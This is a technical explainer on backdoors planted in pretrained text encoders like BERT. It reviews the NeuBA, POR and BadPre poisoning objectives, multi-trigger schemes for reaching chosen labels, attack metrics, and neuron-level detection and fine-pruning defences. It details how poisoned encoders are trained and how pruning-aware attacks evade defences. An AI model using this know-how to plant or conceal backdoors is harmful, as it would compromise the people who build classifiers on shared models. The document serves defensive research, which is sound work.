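# Finding and pruning backdoor neurons in pretrained text encoders

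## Feed-forward neurons and backdoors planted before fine-tuning

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that another program can use to sort reviews, filter spam or flag abuse. Most people download a pretrained encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa from a public site and fine-tune it for their own task with a modest amount of labelled data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. The model works normally unless its input contains a trigger, a word, symbol or phrase chosen by the attacker. In 2021 several research groups showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the encoder itself, before anyone has picked a task for it, and that the backdoor often survives fine-tuning. Such a backdoor is called task-agnostic, and it usually ties the trigger to an output vector rather than to a label such as "spam".

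One proposed remedy is to find the neurons that carry the backdoor and delete them. Papers on the subject do not all use "neuron" in the same sense, so it helps to define the term before asking whether the remedy works.

### One block of BERT

BERT-base, the smaller of the two models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*, is a stack of 12 layers, or blocks, with 110 million parameters. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts a special classification token called [CLS] in front, and gives every token a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors in two steps, following the transformer design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. The first step, the attention sublayer, mixes information between tokens: each of its 12 heads computes, for every token, a weighted average over the whole text. The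 second step, the feed-forward sublayer, handles each token separately:

FFN(x) = W₂·GELU(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the token's vector. The matrix W₁ expands it from 768 numbers to 3,072. GELU then leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero, and W₂ reduces the result back to 768 numbers.

The layer adds each sublayer's output to the vector that went in, so each token has a running vector, the main stream, which 24 sublayers update in turn. In BERT, a normalisation step rescales this vector after each addition, an ordering that *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls Post-LN. The feed-forward sublayer never mixes tokens, so a backdoor trigger in the middle of a sentence can affect the [CLS] position only through attention.

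An intermediate neuron is one of the 3,072 numbers that come out of GELU. Twelve layers of them make 36,864. Write aᵢ for the activation of neuron i and vᵢ for the matching column of W₂, and the formula becomes a sum:

FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂v₃₀₇₂ + b₂

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes this sum as a kind of lookup. Each neuron's row of W₁ detects a pattern in the input, and its column of W₂ is the vector the neuron adds when that pattern is present. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the same decomposition. This decomposition makes pruning a natural idea, because a few neurons might detect the trigger and add the attacker's vector, with nothing else depending on them. That is a guess about what training produces, and the formula does not guarantee it.

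A sublayer output unit is one of the 768 coordinates that an attention or feed-forward sublayer writes back to the main stream. BERT-base has 18,432 of these units (24 sublayers of 768). In a feed-forward sublayer, each output unit combines contributions from all 3,072 intermediate neurons. Deleting an intermediate neuron removes one vector from the sum that forms the sublayer's output, whereas deleting an output unit blanks one coordinate of that output, although the main stream still carries that coordinate from earlier layers. In *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023) count intermediate neurons, read them at the [CLS] position and treat one as active when its value after GELU is above zero. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) prune output units of both kinds of sublayer. Both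 groups use the word "neurons" for these different units, so their pruning percentages can't be compared.

### Three ways to poison the training objective

BERT learns in two stages. In pretraining, the training program selects 15 per cent of the tokens in unlabelled text and replaces most of them with a mask token, and BERT learns to predict the originals. It also learns to tell whether one sentence follows another. In fine-tuning, the user adds one new weight matrix, with one row per label, that takes as input the [CLS] vector, the encoder's output at the first token. Training on labelled examples then updates all of the encoder's parameters along with the new matrix.

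The attacker works between the two stages, or during the first. NeuBA, the attack of Zhang and colleagues, adds one term to the pretraining loss:

L = L_PT + L_BD

L_PT is the ordinary pretraining loss on clean text, which keeps the encoder useful. For L_BD, the attacker copies each clean sentence, inserts a trigger t, and penalises any difference between the encoder's output for the copy and a fixed target vector v_t. After enough training steps, the output for clean text is roughly the same as before, and the output for triggered text is close to v_t regardless of the rest of the sentence. The BERT version has six triggers, all mathematical symbols such as "≈" and "⊗", each with its own target vector.

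POR (for "predefined output representation") gets to the same place by another route. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, make two copies of a clean BERT and freeze one as a reference. Let Tᵢ be the output at token i in the copy under attack and T′ᵢ the output in the frozen copy. The losses, with MSE for mean squared error and V for the target vector, are:

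clean text: Σ MSE(Tᵢ, T′ᵢ) over all tokens

triggered text: Σ MSE(Tᵢ, T′ᵢ) over all tokens except [CLS], plus MSE(T_CLS, V)

POR requires the encoder to keep its original outputs on clean text, while NeuBA only requires it to stay good at its pretraining task. Shen and colleagues used 100,000 clean texts and, for each trigger, 20,000 texts with the trigger inserted five times. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) poisoned RoBERTa-base with an attack of this family in under 25 minutes on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

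*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) trains an encoder to produce bad representations when a trigger is present, without specifying a target vector. Chen and colleagues insert a rare string such as "cf" or "mn" into a sentence, replace the correct answers for the masked words with random words, and train on these sentences mixed with clean ones. When they used antonyms instead of random words, the backdoor did not carry over to later tasks, perhaps because a word and its antonym fit the same contexts. They measured how much the backdoor reduced accuracy, not whether an attacker could control the output. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, accuracy on triggered text was 92.2 per cent for a clean model and 51.3 per cent for a backdoored one.

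*UOR* (2023) concludes that BadPre disrupts a model and does not activate chosen labels, which would mean it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. That distinction seems less clear from the results on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. The triggered model scored 31.6 per cent accuracy and an F1 of zero, so it did not identify a single true paraphrase. This is the pattern of a model that gives the same answer every time. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed that BadPre triggers can push a classifier to one particular label, and they score all three attacks the same way.

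### From target vector to label

The classifier gives the target vector v_t the label whose row in its weight matrix scores highest. The user initializes this matrix randomly and trains it after the attacker has published the encoder, so the attacker cannot know in advance which label v_t will get. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT with several random seeds, the label that a given trigger produced changed from seed to seed.

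The attacker therefore plants several triggers and tests them later. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes the attacker querying the finished classifier, once it is online, with each trigger until one yields the wanted label. The triggers' target vectors have to produce different labels, so attackers spread them out. Shen and colleagues start from the two-label case, where V gives the scores W·V + b and −V gives −W·V + b, which reverses the ranking as long as the bias b is small. Their better scheme divides the 768 coordinates into three blocks and fills each with +1 or −1, which makes eight vectors. Averaged over ten repetitions, those eight triggers reached 95 per cent of the labels on a four-topic news set and 67.8 per cent on a nine-class YouTube set. Sixteen triggers raised the second figure to 82 per cent. A defender who removes most of the triggers may still fail, since one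 surviving trigger may be all the attacker needs.

### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate (ASR) is the standard measure. For a trigger t and a label C, insert t into every test text whose true label is not C, and then:

ASR(t, C) = number of these texts classified as C ÷ number of these texts

Zhu and colleagues take the highest value over all labels as each trigger's ASR, then report the average and maximum over triggers. The average and maximum can differ widely. When Shen and colleagues tested the NeuBA encoder that its makers had uploaded, the six triggers had success rates from 6.5 to 98.7 per cent, with an average of 31 per cent. An attacker who can query the classifier gets the maximum, because they can test the triggers and use the most successful one.

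ASR does not fall to zero when a backdoor disappears, because even a clean classifier makes mistakes, and the formula counts any input misclassified as C as a success for the trigger. A model that is wrong on 10 per cent of a balanced two-label test set must have an ASR of at least 10 per cent for one of the labels, with or without a trigger. Zhu and colleagues report that their own repair left a maximum ASR of 12 to 15 per cent on SST-2 in the three BERT encoders. Clean accuracy (accuracy without a trigger) was about 90 per cent, so most of the remaining ASR is probably ordinary error. The minimum ASR varies with the dataset. On OLID, a collection of offensive posts, Zhang and colleagues recorded an ASR of 30.4 per cent for one label with an older attack that reached no more than 13 per cent on SST-2.

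Shen and colleagues object to ASR for a different reason. The result depends on how many triggers the experimenter inserts, because one may have no effect in a long text and several will overwhelm a short one. Their alternative, E, is the smallest number of insertions at random positions that makes the classifier switch to the trigger's label, so the best an attacker can achieve is an E of 1. The two measures can differ sharply. The NeuBA trigger with the 98.7 per cent success rate, for example, had an average E of 4.38. The ASR test put the trigger at the start of the text, while the E test inserted it at random positions, so position seems to matter a good deal for that model.

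### Why fine-tuning does not wash the backdoor out

Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder to reduce its errors on the user's examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the loss doesn't depend on how the encoder responds to it, and that response changes only as a side effect of other, mostly small, changes. Zhang and colleagues chose rare symbols as triggers for this reason. They tested the reasoning by planting triggers of varying rarity, from tokens that occur in the fine-tuning data to tokens several steps removed from anything in it. Triggers that occurred in the data had much lower success rates than rarer ones, under 20 per cent on the Enron spam set.

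Rarity cannot fully explain why backdoors survive fine-tuning, however. Shen and colleagues used "the" as a trigger. It occurred 40,124 times in 8,000 fine-tuning texts, yet the backdoor survived with an E of 1.72, better than "useful", which occurred 128 times. The triggers that became less effective were words that mattered to the task. In sentiment classification, "bad" needed 14.8 insertions and "great" 8.4. Shen and colleagues also found that a few instances of "the" in a normal text were not enough to produce the target vector; it took a certain number. This may reconcile the two papers, since ordinary reviews would then seldom have set off the backdoor, and fine-tuning would have had little opportunity to correct it.

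More fine-tuning data weakens a backdoor. Shen and colleagues found that most triggers were unaffected by small fine-tuning sets, weakened from about 128,000 examples and stopped working at 512,000, which is more than most users have. Extra passes over the same data made little difference after the first few. Zhang and colleagues report that higher learning rates also weaken NeuBA, though these rates can lower clean accuracy. When the user freezes the encoder and trains only a small set of added parameters, as in the prompt-tuning that Wei and colleagues study, the backdoor persists however much data there is.

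These measurements on text encoders date from 2021 to 2023, but the problem persists. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor for vision encoders that survives clean fine-tuning of the entire model. The paper describes NeuBA as dependent on frozen layers, but all parameters were trainable in the original NeuBA experiments.

### Who does the cleaning

Two kinds of defender, with different resources, could try to remove such a backdoor. One is a user who has a fine-tuned classifier and clean examples from its task. This user can fine-prune the classifier by deleting the neurons with low activation on those examples and retraining the rest, and only has to protect accuracy on that one task. The defender in Zhang and colleagues' pruning experiments is this kind of user.

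A platform that hosts encoders for download has to clean them before it knows what tasks they will be used for. Zhu and colleagues study this case and give the defender only unlabelled text, which in their main experiments is 20,000 passages from a corpus of books. A later user may need a neuron that seems inactive on this text, and the platform cannot check the cleaned encoder on that user's task. The platform also does not know the triggers, or whether a given encoder has any, so its cleaning method must not harm encoders that were never backdoored.

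## Measuring which neurons a trigger activates

A researcher who knows the trigger can run the same sentences through an encoder with and without it and compare the activations. The inserted word causes any difference in a neuron's activation. This comparison doesn't show whether the neuron contributes to the wrong label, which is harder to determine.

At least for POR, the 12 layers are the right place to look for the backdoor, rather than the embedding table, which gives each token its starting vector before the first layer. Shen and colleagues tested this by swapping parts between a clean and a backdoored BERT. On triggered text, the clean table with the backdoored layers gave the same output as the fully backdoored model (a cosine similarity of 1.00, meaning the vectors point the same way). The backdoored table with the clean layers gave an unrelated output (−0.02). Because they swapped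 the attention and feed-forward sublayers together, the test can't show which of them matters.

### The overlap ratio

Zhu and colleagues made the paired comparison on clean BERT and on encoders backdoored with POR and NeuBA. Their sentences came from SST-2, from HSOL (posts labelled for hate speech and offensive language) and from AG News (news items sorted by topic). They inserted "cf" or "mn" for POR and "≈" or "≡" for NeuBA, then recorded which intermediate neurons were active (above zero after GELU) at the [CLS] position. Let A be the number of neurons active both with and without the trigger, and B the number active with it. Then:

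overlap ratio = A ÷ B

The remaining B − A neurons are the trigger-only neurons, active on text with the trigger and inactive on the same text without it.

Adding one odd word barely changes a sentence, so a clean encoder should use mostly the same neurons with and without it. A backdoored encoder has to produce a completely different output vector when the word is its trigger, and Zhu and colleagues expected it to use different neurons to do so. In their pilot experiment, the overlap in neurons was high in clean BERT and low in both backdoored encoders. The overlap rose after they repaired the encoders with RECIPE, their method of continuing pretraining while shrinking selected weights.

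The ratio does not account for neurons that the trigger switches off. If a trigger silenced half of the usual neurons and activated no new ones, A would equal B and the overlap would be 1. Zhu and colleagues took their definition of a neuron from *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which uses a symmetric measure of overlap, A ÷ √(B·C), where C is the number of neurons active without the trigger. In the same example, that measure would be about 0.71.

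Su and colleagues compared trained prompts in models without backdoors. Two prompts trained for the same task from different random seeds had an overlap of only 39.4 per cent in the top three layers of RoBERTa-large, and prompts trained for different tasks had an overlap of 21.4 per cent. Swapping a whole prompt is a much bigger change than inserting "cf", so these figures are not a benchmark for triggers. But they do mean that a low overlap by itself is weak evidence of a backdoor, which is why the clean BERT is essential to Zhu and colleagues' pilot.

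### Trigger-only neurons before and after repair

Zhu and colleagues also counted the trigger-only neurons before and after the repair. The table shows these counts and the maximum ASR that remained after they fine-tuned the repaired encoders.

| Encoder and text | Trigger-only neurons before repair | Share of all 36,864 | After repair | After as a share of before | Maximum ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
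| POR, SST-2 | 1,455 | 3.9% | 749 | 51% | 15.2% |
| POR, HSOL | 1,209 | 3.3% | 585 | 48% | 6.2% |
| POR, AG News | 1,522 | 4.1% | 241 | 16% | 10.9% |
| NeuBA, SST-2 | 2,065 | 5.6% | 1,535 | 74% | 12.3% |
| NeuBA, HSOL | 1,555 | 4.2% | 486 | 31% | 5.5% |
| NeuBA, AG News | 1,633 | 4.4% | 670 | 41% | 6.6% |

Before repair, a trigger activated between 3.3 and 5.6 per cent of the intermediate neurons that were inactive on the same text without the trigger. That is a small part of the encoder, but equivalent to between 39 and 67 per cent of one layer.

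The number of trigger-only neurons fell in all six cases. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that RECIPE had corrected the parameters behind the backdoor, but the size of the fall fits that interpretation less well. For NeuBA on SST-2, the maximum ASR fell from 100 to 12.3 per cent, roughly what ordinary classification errors would produce, yet the encoder still had about three quarters as many trigger-only neurons as before. It also had twice as many as the repaired POR encoder on the same dataset, even though its ASR was slightly lower.

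The simplest explanation is that many of these neurons respond to the trigger without contributing to the backdoor. But some may have helped produce the target vector before RECIPE weakened them. In the BERT experiments, RECIPE changed only the weights of W₁, the matrix that determines how strongly each neuron activates, and pushed them towards zero. A neuron with smaller weights may activate more weakly but still above zero, so it would count as trigger-only both before and after. Some of the 1,535 may also be newly trigger-only, since the totals don't identify individual neurons. The counts do show that a large number of trigger-only neurons is not enough to make the attack work.

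Any extra word will activate a few neurons, so it would help to know how many trigger-only neurons a clean encoder has. Zhu and colleagues include clean BERT in their overlap comparison but not in these counts. The repaired encoders could serve as a rough baseline. Subtracting their counts leaves 530 to 1,281 neurons (1.4 to 3.5 per cent of the total) that might be due to the backdoor. But repaired encoders have had extra training and have smaller weights, so they may respond to a harmless word differently from clean BERT. A better control would be to run the same backdoored encoder on the same sentences with a rare non-trigger word inserted.

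Counts can differ between datasets because of the triggers or the sentences. In the pilot, "cf" was the POR trigger for both SST-2 and HSOL. If the counts used the same triggers, the difference between 1,455 and 1,209 comes from the sentences alone. For NeuBA, only SST-2 used "≈", so its large remainder could be due to the symbol or to the sentences. The POR encoder also kept its highest count on SST-2, which is weak evidence that the sentences are the cause.

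### What counts as active

GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. That probability is always positive, so the output is above zero exactly when the input is. The zero threshold therefore checks only the sign of a neuron's output, not its size. A neuron whose output rises from −0.01 to 0.01 when the trigger is added counts as trigger-only, while one whose output rises from 0.1 to 5 counts as shared, even though it now adds fifty times as much of its vector to the layer's output.

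Su and colleagues wrote their definition for ReLU, an activation function that sets negative inputs to zero, so an inactive neuron contributes nothing. With GELU, a neuron with a negative input can still contribute a small negative amount, down to about −0.17. To avoid this problem, *MoEfication* (2021) converted a BERT-Large to ReLU and trained it further, after which more than 80 per cent of inputs activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) uses ReLU models to avoid choosing a threshold, but also reports that the inputs to GELU are strongly skewed towards negative values. A sign test on BERT is therefore probably informative, though crude. When negative outputs matter, *Sparsing Law* (2024) recommends judging neurons by the size of their contribution, with a separate cutoff for each layer because one cutoff rarely suits all layers.

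The method must also specify how to use a neuron's values across many sentences to classify it as active or inactive. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* reports that different inputs activate different neurons, and that every neuron is active on some input. If a neuron counted as active whenever it fired on any clean sentence, a large enough sample would therefore leave almost no trigger-only neurons. Averaging can mislead too, because GELU limits how negative a value can be but not how positive. A neuron at −0.05 on 99 sentences and at 6 on the hundredth has a positive average, despite being inactive on 99 per cent of them. *Unnatural language processing* (2023), which compares the neurons that different prompts activate, counts a neuron as active if it is above zero in more than 20 per cent of cases.

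Zhu and colleagues do not state which rule they used, and the scripts described in their code release cover repair and attack tests but not neuron counts. The rule matters for the percentages because, even with identical activations, a count averaged over individual sentences could differ a good deal from a count of neurons that are active on average.

### Reading only the [CLS] position

Recording neurons at [CLS] makes sense because the attack targets the output there. But the trigger is elsewhere in the sentence, and neurons at the trigger's position may help recognise it.

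Shen and colleagues examined attention in a POR-backdoored BERT on the sentence "I love the uw movie", where the trigger "uw" is split into two tokens, "u" and "##w". In the first three layers, "u" attended to "##w". The [CLS] token attended strongly to "u" only in layers 7 to 12. Inserting "u" alone never produced the target vector, however many copies they used. So the encoder seems to combine the two tokens at the trigger's position first and pass the result to [CLS] later. A recording made at [CLS] would miss the neurons involved in the early step.

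This pattern comes from one sentence, with the attention heads of each layer combined, though Shen and colleagues report similar patterns for others. If the encoders in the neuron counts work the same way, most of their trigger-only neurons should be in the upper six layers. They would then make up 6.6 to 11.2 per cent of the neurons there, a considerably higher share than in the whole encoder. Checking this would require counts for each layer, but Zhu and colleagues give only totals.

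### Measuring the size of the change

Recording how far each neuron moves avoids the threshold problem. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) does this for an image classifier with a measure called trigger-activated change. Applied to a single text neuron i, it would be:

TACᵢ = average over texts x of |aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x with trigger)|

This measure detects neurons that the trigger suppresses as well as those it excites, and a tiny change in activation that crosses zero has little effect on it. The original experiment trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on poisoned pictures and computed the change for each channel, the image-model counterpart of a neuron.

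*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares whole distributions of activations in a text model, plotting two output units from the feed-forward part of layer 8 in a backdoored BERT on SST-2 sentences with and without triggers. The trigger clearly shifted one unit's distribution but hardly changed the other's. This is consistent with a trigger affecting some units much more than others, but two hand-picked units can't show how many are strongly affected.

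The backdoor in that experiment was also specific to one task, unlike NeuBA and POR. Yi and colleagues planted it during fine-tuning by poisoning 20 per cent of the labelled training examples so that rare words such as "cf" led to one chosen label. They measured the 768 outputs of each block, so their results don't directly show what proportion of intermediate neurons was involved.

Yi and colleagues turned the observation into a detector that works without knowing the trigger. They compute the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each output unit on clean validation text. A new text's score is the share of units whose values lie within 3σᵢ of μᵢ. If the clean values followed a normal distribution, about 0.3 per cent would fall outside this range, or fewer than 30 of the 9,216 units in BERT-base. The range is set separately for each unit to reflect its ordinary variation, unlike a fixed threshold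 at zero.

The score separated triggered from clean text well. On SST-2 with rare-word triggers, a randomly chosen triggered sentence scored as more abnormal than a randomly chosen clean one 98.8 per cent of the time. The average over four datasets and four kinds of attack was 95.8 per cent. Yi and colleagues then trained the backdoor to keep activations close to their clean values. This substantially reduced the overall distance from clean values, but some units stayed far outside their normal range, and the defence weakened only moderately.

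### Responding to the trigger and causing the error

A neuron responds to a trigger if its activation changes when the trigger appears. It causes the misclassification if restoring its clean activation, with the trigger still in the text, prevents the error or makes it less likely. The paired measurements above, including trigger-activated change, test only whether a neuron responds. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) nevertheless treats the size of a neuron's change as a measure of its contribution to the attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong, for example if the neuron adds a vector that has little effect on the label, or if it changes only because earlier layers have already moved the [CLS] vector. In the second case, deleting the neuron would not undo that earlier shift.

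*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes to find neurons whose activations reflected particular facts, but deleting single neurons had very little effect. The paper suggests that the model may have computed the fact earlier, or that other neurons may serve the same function. Such redundancy also means that a neuron can contribute to a backdoor even if deleting it alone makes no difference.

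In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence from a backdoored language model. They studied text-generating models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in which a three-word trigger makes the model continue an English prompt in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They call a feature a detector if it reliably separates triggered text from other text, and a "causal handle" only if removing it suppresses the language switch or adding it to a clean prompt produces one.

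In layer 15 of the larger model, features from the attention sublayer, the feed-forward sublayer and the main stream could all detect the trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. Only the main-stream features gave much control over the switch to French. Removing a selected group of them cut the rate of French continuations from 82 to 3 per cent. One attention feature detected the trigger perfectly, but removing the features selected with it did nothing to stop the switch. Antoun and colleagues also found features in the last layer that tracked the French output without controlling it. After they removed these, the model switched to French 77 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent before.

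This only partly applies to BERT. The features are directions in a vector space, not single neurons. Switching to French also uses an ability the model already had, whereas NeuBA's target vectors are arbitrary. The main stream contains the output of all earlier layers, so removing something there is a stronger intervention than removing one sublayer's contribution. Feed-forward layers may still be essential as a group. In a toy model of 338,000 parameters, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) replaced the output of individual feed-forward modules with its average, and the triggered behaviour disappeared. A finer test, which substituted activations from text without the trigger, disrupted the model too much to be conclusive.

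When a text looked suspicious, Yi and colleagues forced every output unit in BERT back into a range learned from clean text. On SST-2 with rare-word triggers, the classifier then labelled 81.1 per cent of triggered sentences correctly, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 18.9 per cent. Abnormal activations therefore help cause the errors, at least collectively and for this task-specific backdoor. Because the method restricts all the units at once, it cannot identify which ones are responsible, and Yi and colleagues say the underlying mechanism needs further study.

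Finding the responsible neurons would require intervening on smaller groups and using the trigger to check the result. Researchers who plant their own backdoors can do this, but a defender usually cannot even compute the trigger-activated change, as *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* points out. The defender has to choose which neurons to remove based on how they behave on clean text.

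## Fine-pruning adapted to feed-forward layers

The usual rule for choosing which neurons to prune comes from *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which removes the neurons least active on clean inputs and then retrains the rest. Liu and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers at the time. BERT differs from those networks in ways that affect which neurons the rule removes.

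### The original method

Liu and colleagues consider a user who outsources training a classifier and receives a model that may contain a backdoor. The user has clean validation examples but does not know the trigger. They argue that a model that learned a backdoor without losing accuracy must have had spare capacity. In face and speech recognition networks, they found neurons that were dormant on clean inputs and became active when the trigger was present.

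To look for such neurons, the user runs the model on N clean inputs and averages each neuron's activation. This average is the dormancy score:

sᵢ = (1/N) · Σ aᵢ(x)

The user then removes neurons in order, lowest score first, checking accuracy along the way and stopping once it falls below a preset limit. The networks used ReLU, which never outputs a negative number, so a score of zero meant the neuron was inactive on every clean input.

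Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changes nothing. The second removes neurons that only the trigger activates, which weakens the attack while accuracy holds. The third removes neurons needed for accuracy on clean inputs. They pruned only the last convolutional layer, and the attacks collapsed after they had removed 68 to 82 per cent of its neurons. A real user could not see when this happened and would have to use accuracy alone to decide when to stop. When Liu and colleagues stopped at a 4 per cent loss of accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99 to 0 per cent for faces, from 77 to 13 per cent for speech and from 98 to 35 per cent for traffic signs.

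### Why fine-tuning follows pruning

An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use, and leave the idle neurons in place as decoys. Pruning then removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor intact. Liu and colleagues built this pruning-aware attack themselves. In the speech network, pruning enough to reduce the attack's success to 13 per cent lowered accuracy by 55 per cent instead of 4.

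Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness, in that it can fail against the ordinary attack. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every clean input receives no gradient, so training on clean inputs leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning removed the face backdoor, but the attack still succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time for speech and 92.1 per cent for traffic signs.

Combining pruning with fine-tuning makes it harder for an attacker to preserve a backdoor, because pruning removes one in idle neurons and fine-tuning can alter one in busy neurons. The combination cut attack success on speech to 2 per cent for the ordinary attack and to zero for the pruning-aware one. On traffic signs, the attacks still succeeded 29 and 37 per cent of the time, but any wrong label counted as a success there. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points.

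This reasoning is less reliable for BERT. Its GELU activation has a small slope at moderately negative inputs, so fine-tuning on clean text can still change some idle neurons, which helps the defender. But changing a busy neuron does not necessarily repair it, because training on text without the trigger does little to change the neuron's response to the trigger. Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks with ReLU, and they caution that the defence may not work on every architecture.

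### Deleting a neuron from BERT

Applied to BERT's intermediate neurons, the procedure looks like this:

1. Run clean texts through the encoder and record each neuron's output after GELU.
2. Average the outputs to get a dormancy score for each of the 36,864 neurons.
3. Sort the neurons from lowest to highest score.
4. For the chosen number at the bottom, set the neuron's row of W₁ and its bias to zero.
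5. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean, labelled text.

Step 4 sets the neuron's row and bias to zero, so the input to GELU is zero for every token. Because GELU(0) = 0 × Φ(0) = 0, the neuron outputs zero and adds nothing to the layer's sum. Zeroing only the row isn't enough, because a bias of 1 would still make the neuron output 0.84 on every token.

Zhu and colleagues zero the weights and biases in this way. Shen and colleagues remove neurons just before GELU but rank them by their output after it. Measuring there is sensible because, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out, GELU's outputs feed linearly into the residual stream and its inputs do not. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) sets the activation to zero and leaves the weights unchanged, which has the same immediate effect.

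The two methods can differ once training resumes. The slope of GELU at zero is 0.5, so a neuron whose row is all zeros still receives a gradient through its column of W₂, and fine-tuning can bring it back into use. A mask that holds the activation at zero would prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues do not describe one. However, a revived neuron would have to learn a new row from clean text, so fine-tuning should not simply restore the old trigger detector.

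Each neuron has 768 incoming weights, one bias and 768 outgoing weights, or 1,537 parameters. In their moderate setting, Zhu and colleagues prune 12,288 of the 36,864 neurons, exactly a third:

12,288 × 1,537 = 18,886,656

This disables about 18.9 million parameters, or 17 per cent of BERT-base. Only about half of them have to be set to zero, because a neuron's outgoing weights have no effect when its activation is zero. The count would be different for most recent language models because they use gated feed-forward layers. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) explains that these layers have three weight matrices instead of two. A neuron in a gated layer of the same width would have 2,304 weights.

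### The lowest mean is not the least active

With ReLU, a neuron has the lowest possible score when it always outputs zero. With GELU, it has the lowest score when its input stays near −0.75, where the function reaches its minimum of about −0.17. A neuron whose input is always −4 is much closer to inactive, with an output of about −0.0001. Pruning from lowest to highest score removes the neuron at −0.75 first, even though its output is more than a thousand times larger in magnitude.

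Pruning the first neuron may do little harm. If its output is constant, it adds the same vector to every text, and fine-tuning could make up for the loss by adjusting a bias. A trigger neuron that stays firmly off on clean text is a more serious problem. It is pruned only after every neuron with a more negative average, so it may survive if the defender stops after a third of the neurons. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* found that most inputs to GELU are negative, so a large share of neurons could be in the range where this ordering matters.

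Ranking neurons by their average absolute activation, |aᵢ|, would put those closest to zero first. Zhu and colleagues describe ranking by average activation and do not mention taking absolute values.

### Choices that a transformer forces

Two groups have adapted fine-pruning to BERT in nearly opposite ways.

| Choice | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
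| Unit | Convolutional channel | Sublayer output unit | Intermediate neuron |
| Location | Last convolutional layer | Attention and feed-forward sublayers | Last layer only, or all 12 |
| Clean data | Examples from the task | Examples from the task | 20,000 passages from books |
| Timing | After training on the task | After fine-tuning on the task | Before fine-tuning on any task |
| Amount | Until accuracy passes a limit | Best of 10 to 60% for each dataset | A twelfth, a third, a half or two thirds |

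GELU acts on each intermediate neuron separately. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, argue that such functions encourage features to line up with individual neurons, which pruning relies on. Output units have no such function, so a feature can spread over many of them. They also have no natural "off" state, so a coordinate that averages −2 gets a very low score even though it is active. Zhang and colleagues prune "dormant output neurons" without defining dormancy for values that can be negative.

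Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer because they expected changes there to have the largest effect. In AlexNet, their speech network, everything the classifier receives has passed through that layer. In BERT, a residual connection carries earlier layers' contributions around the last feed-forward sublayer. The POR encoder's [CLS] token was already attending strongly to the trigger at layer 7, so much of the target vector may be in place before layer 12. In their last-layer version, Zhu and colleagues zero all 3,072 neurons without using the dormancy scores, so the sublayer outputs a constant. This still failed to remove the backdoor in most of their tests.

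A defender who prunes all layers must also decide whether to remove the same share of neurons from each layer or rank all the neurons together. A single ranking could remove many neurons from some layers and very few from others, because activity varies widely between layers. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* found that in T5-Base, Google's encoder-decoder model, the average share of active neurons ranged from 1.1 per cent to 12 per cent across layers and was lowest in the middle of the network. Ranking within each layer avoids this imbalance, but it forces the defender to remove often-active neurons from a layer that has few rarely active ones. Zhu and colleagues give only a total for all 12 layers, which suggests that they used a single ranking.

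Zhu and colleagues score neurons only at [CLS]. But the same feed-forward weights process every token, so pruning a neuron removes it everywhere, including at words where it may have been active. The score could also reflect position rather than content, because [CLS] always comes first. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT, a family of text-generating models from Meta, that activated only at the first few positions. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* averages a neuron's activation over all tokens in a string instead of using [CLS] alone. This is closer to the original method, since a convolutional channel applies one filter across the whole picture. It would also cover neurons that are active mainly at other positions. However, a neuron used only at [CLS] could look inactive, because [CLS] is one token among many.

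A platform that scores neurons on general text may delete some that a later task needs. The scores may also be out of date after fine-tuning, because training changes neurons' activity. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that training can reactivate neurons that were silent on an entire batch, and notes that changes in the embedding and attention layers below can be enough to do this. Both adaptations include some training on clean data after pruning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the classifier a second time, while the platform leaves this step to whoever downloads the encoder.

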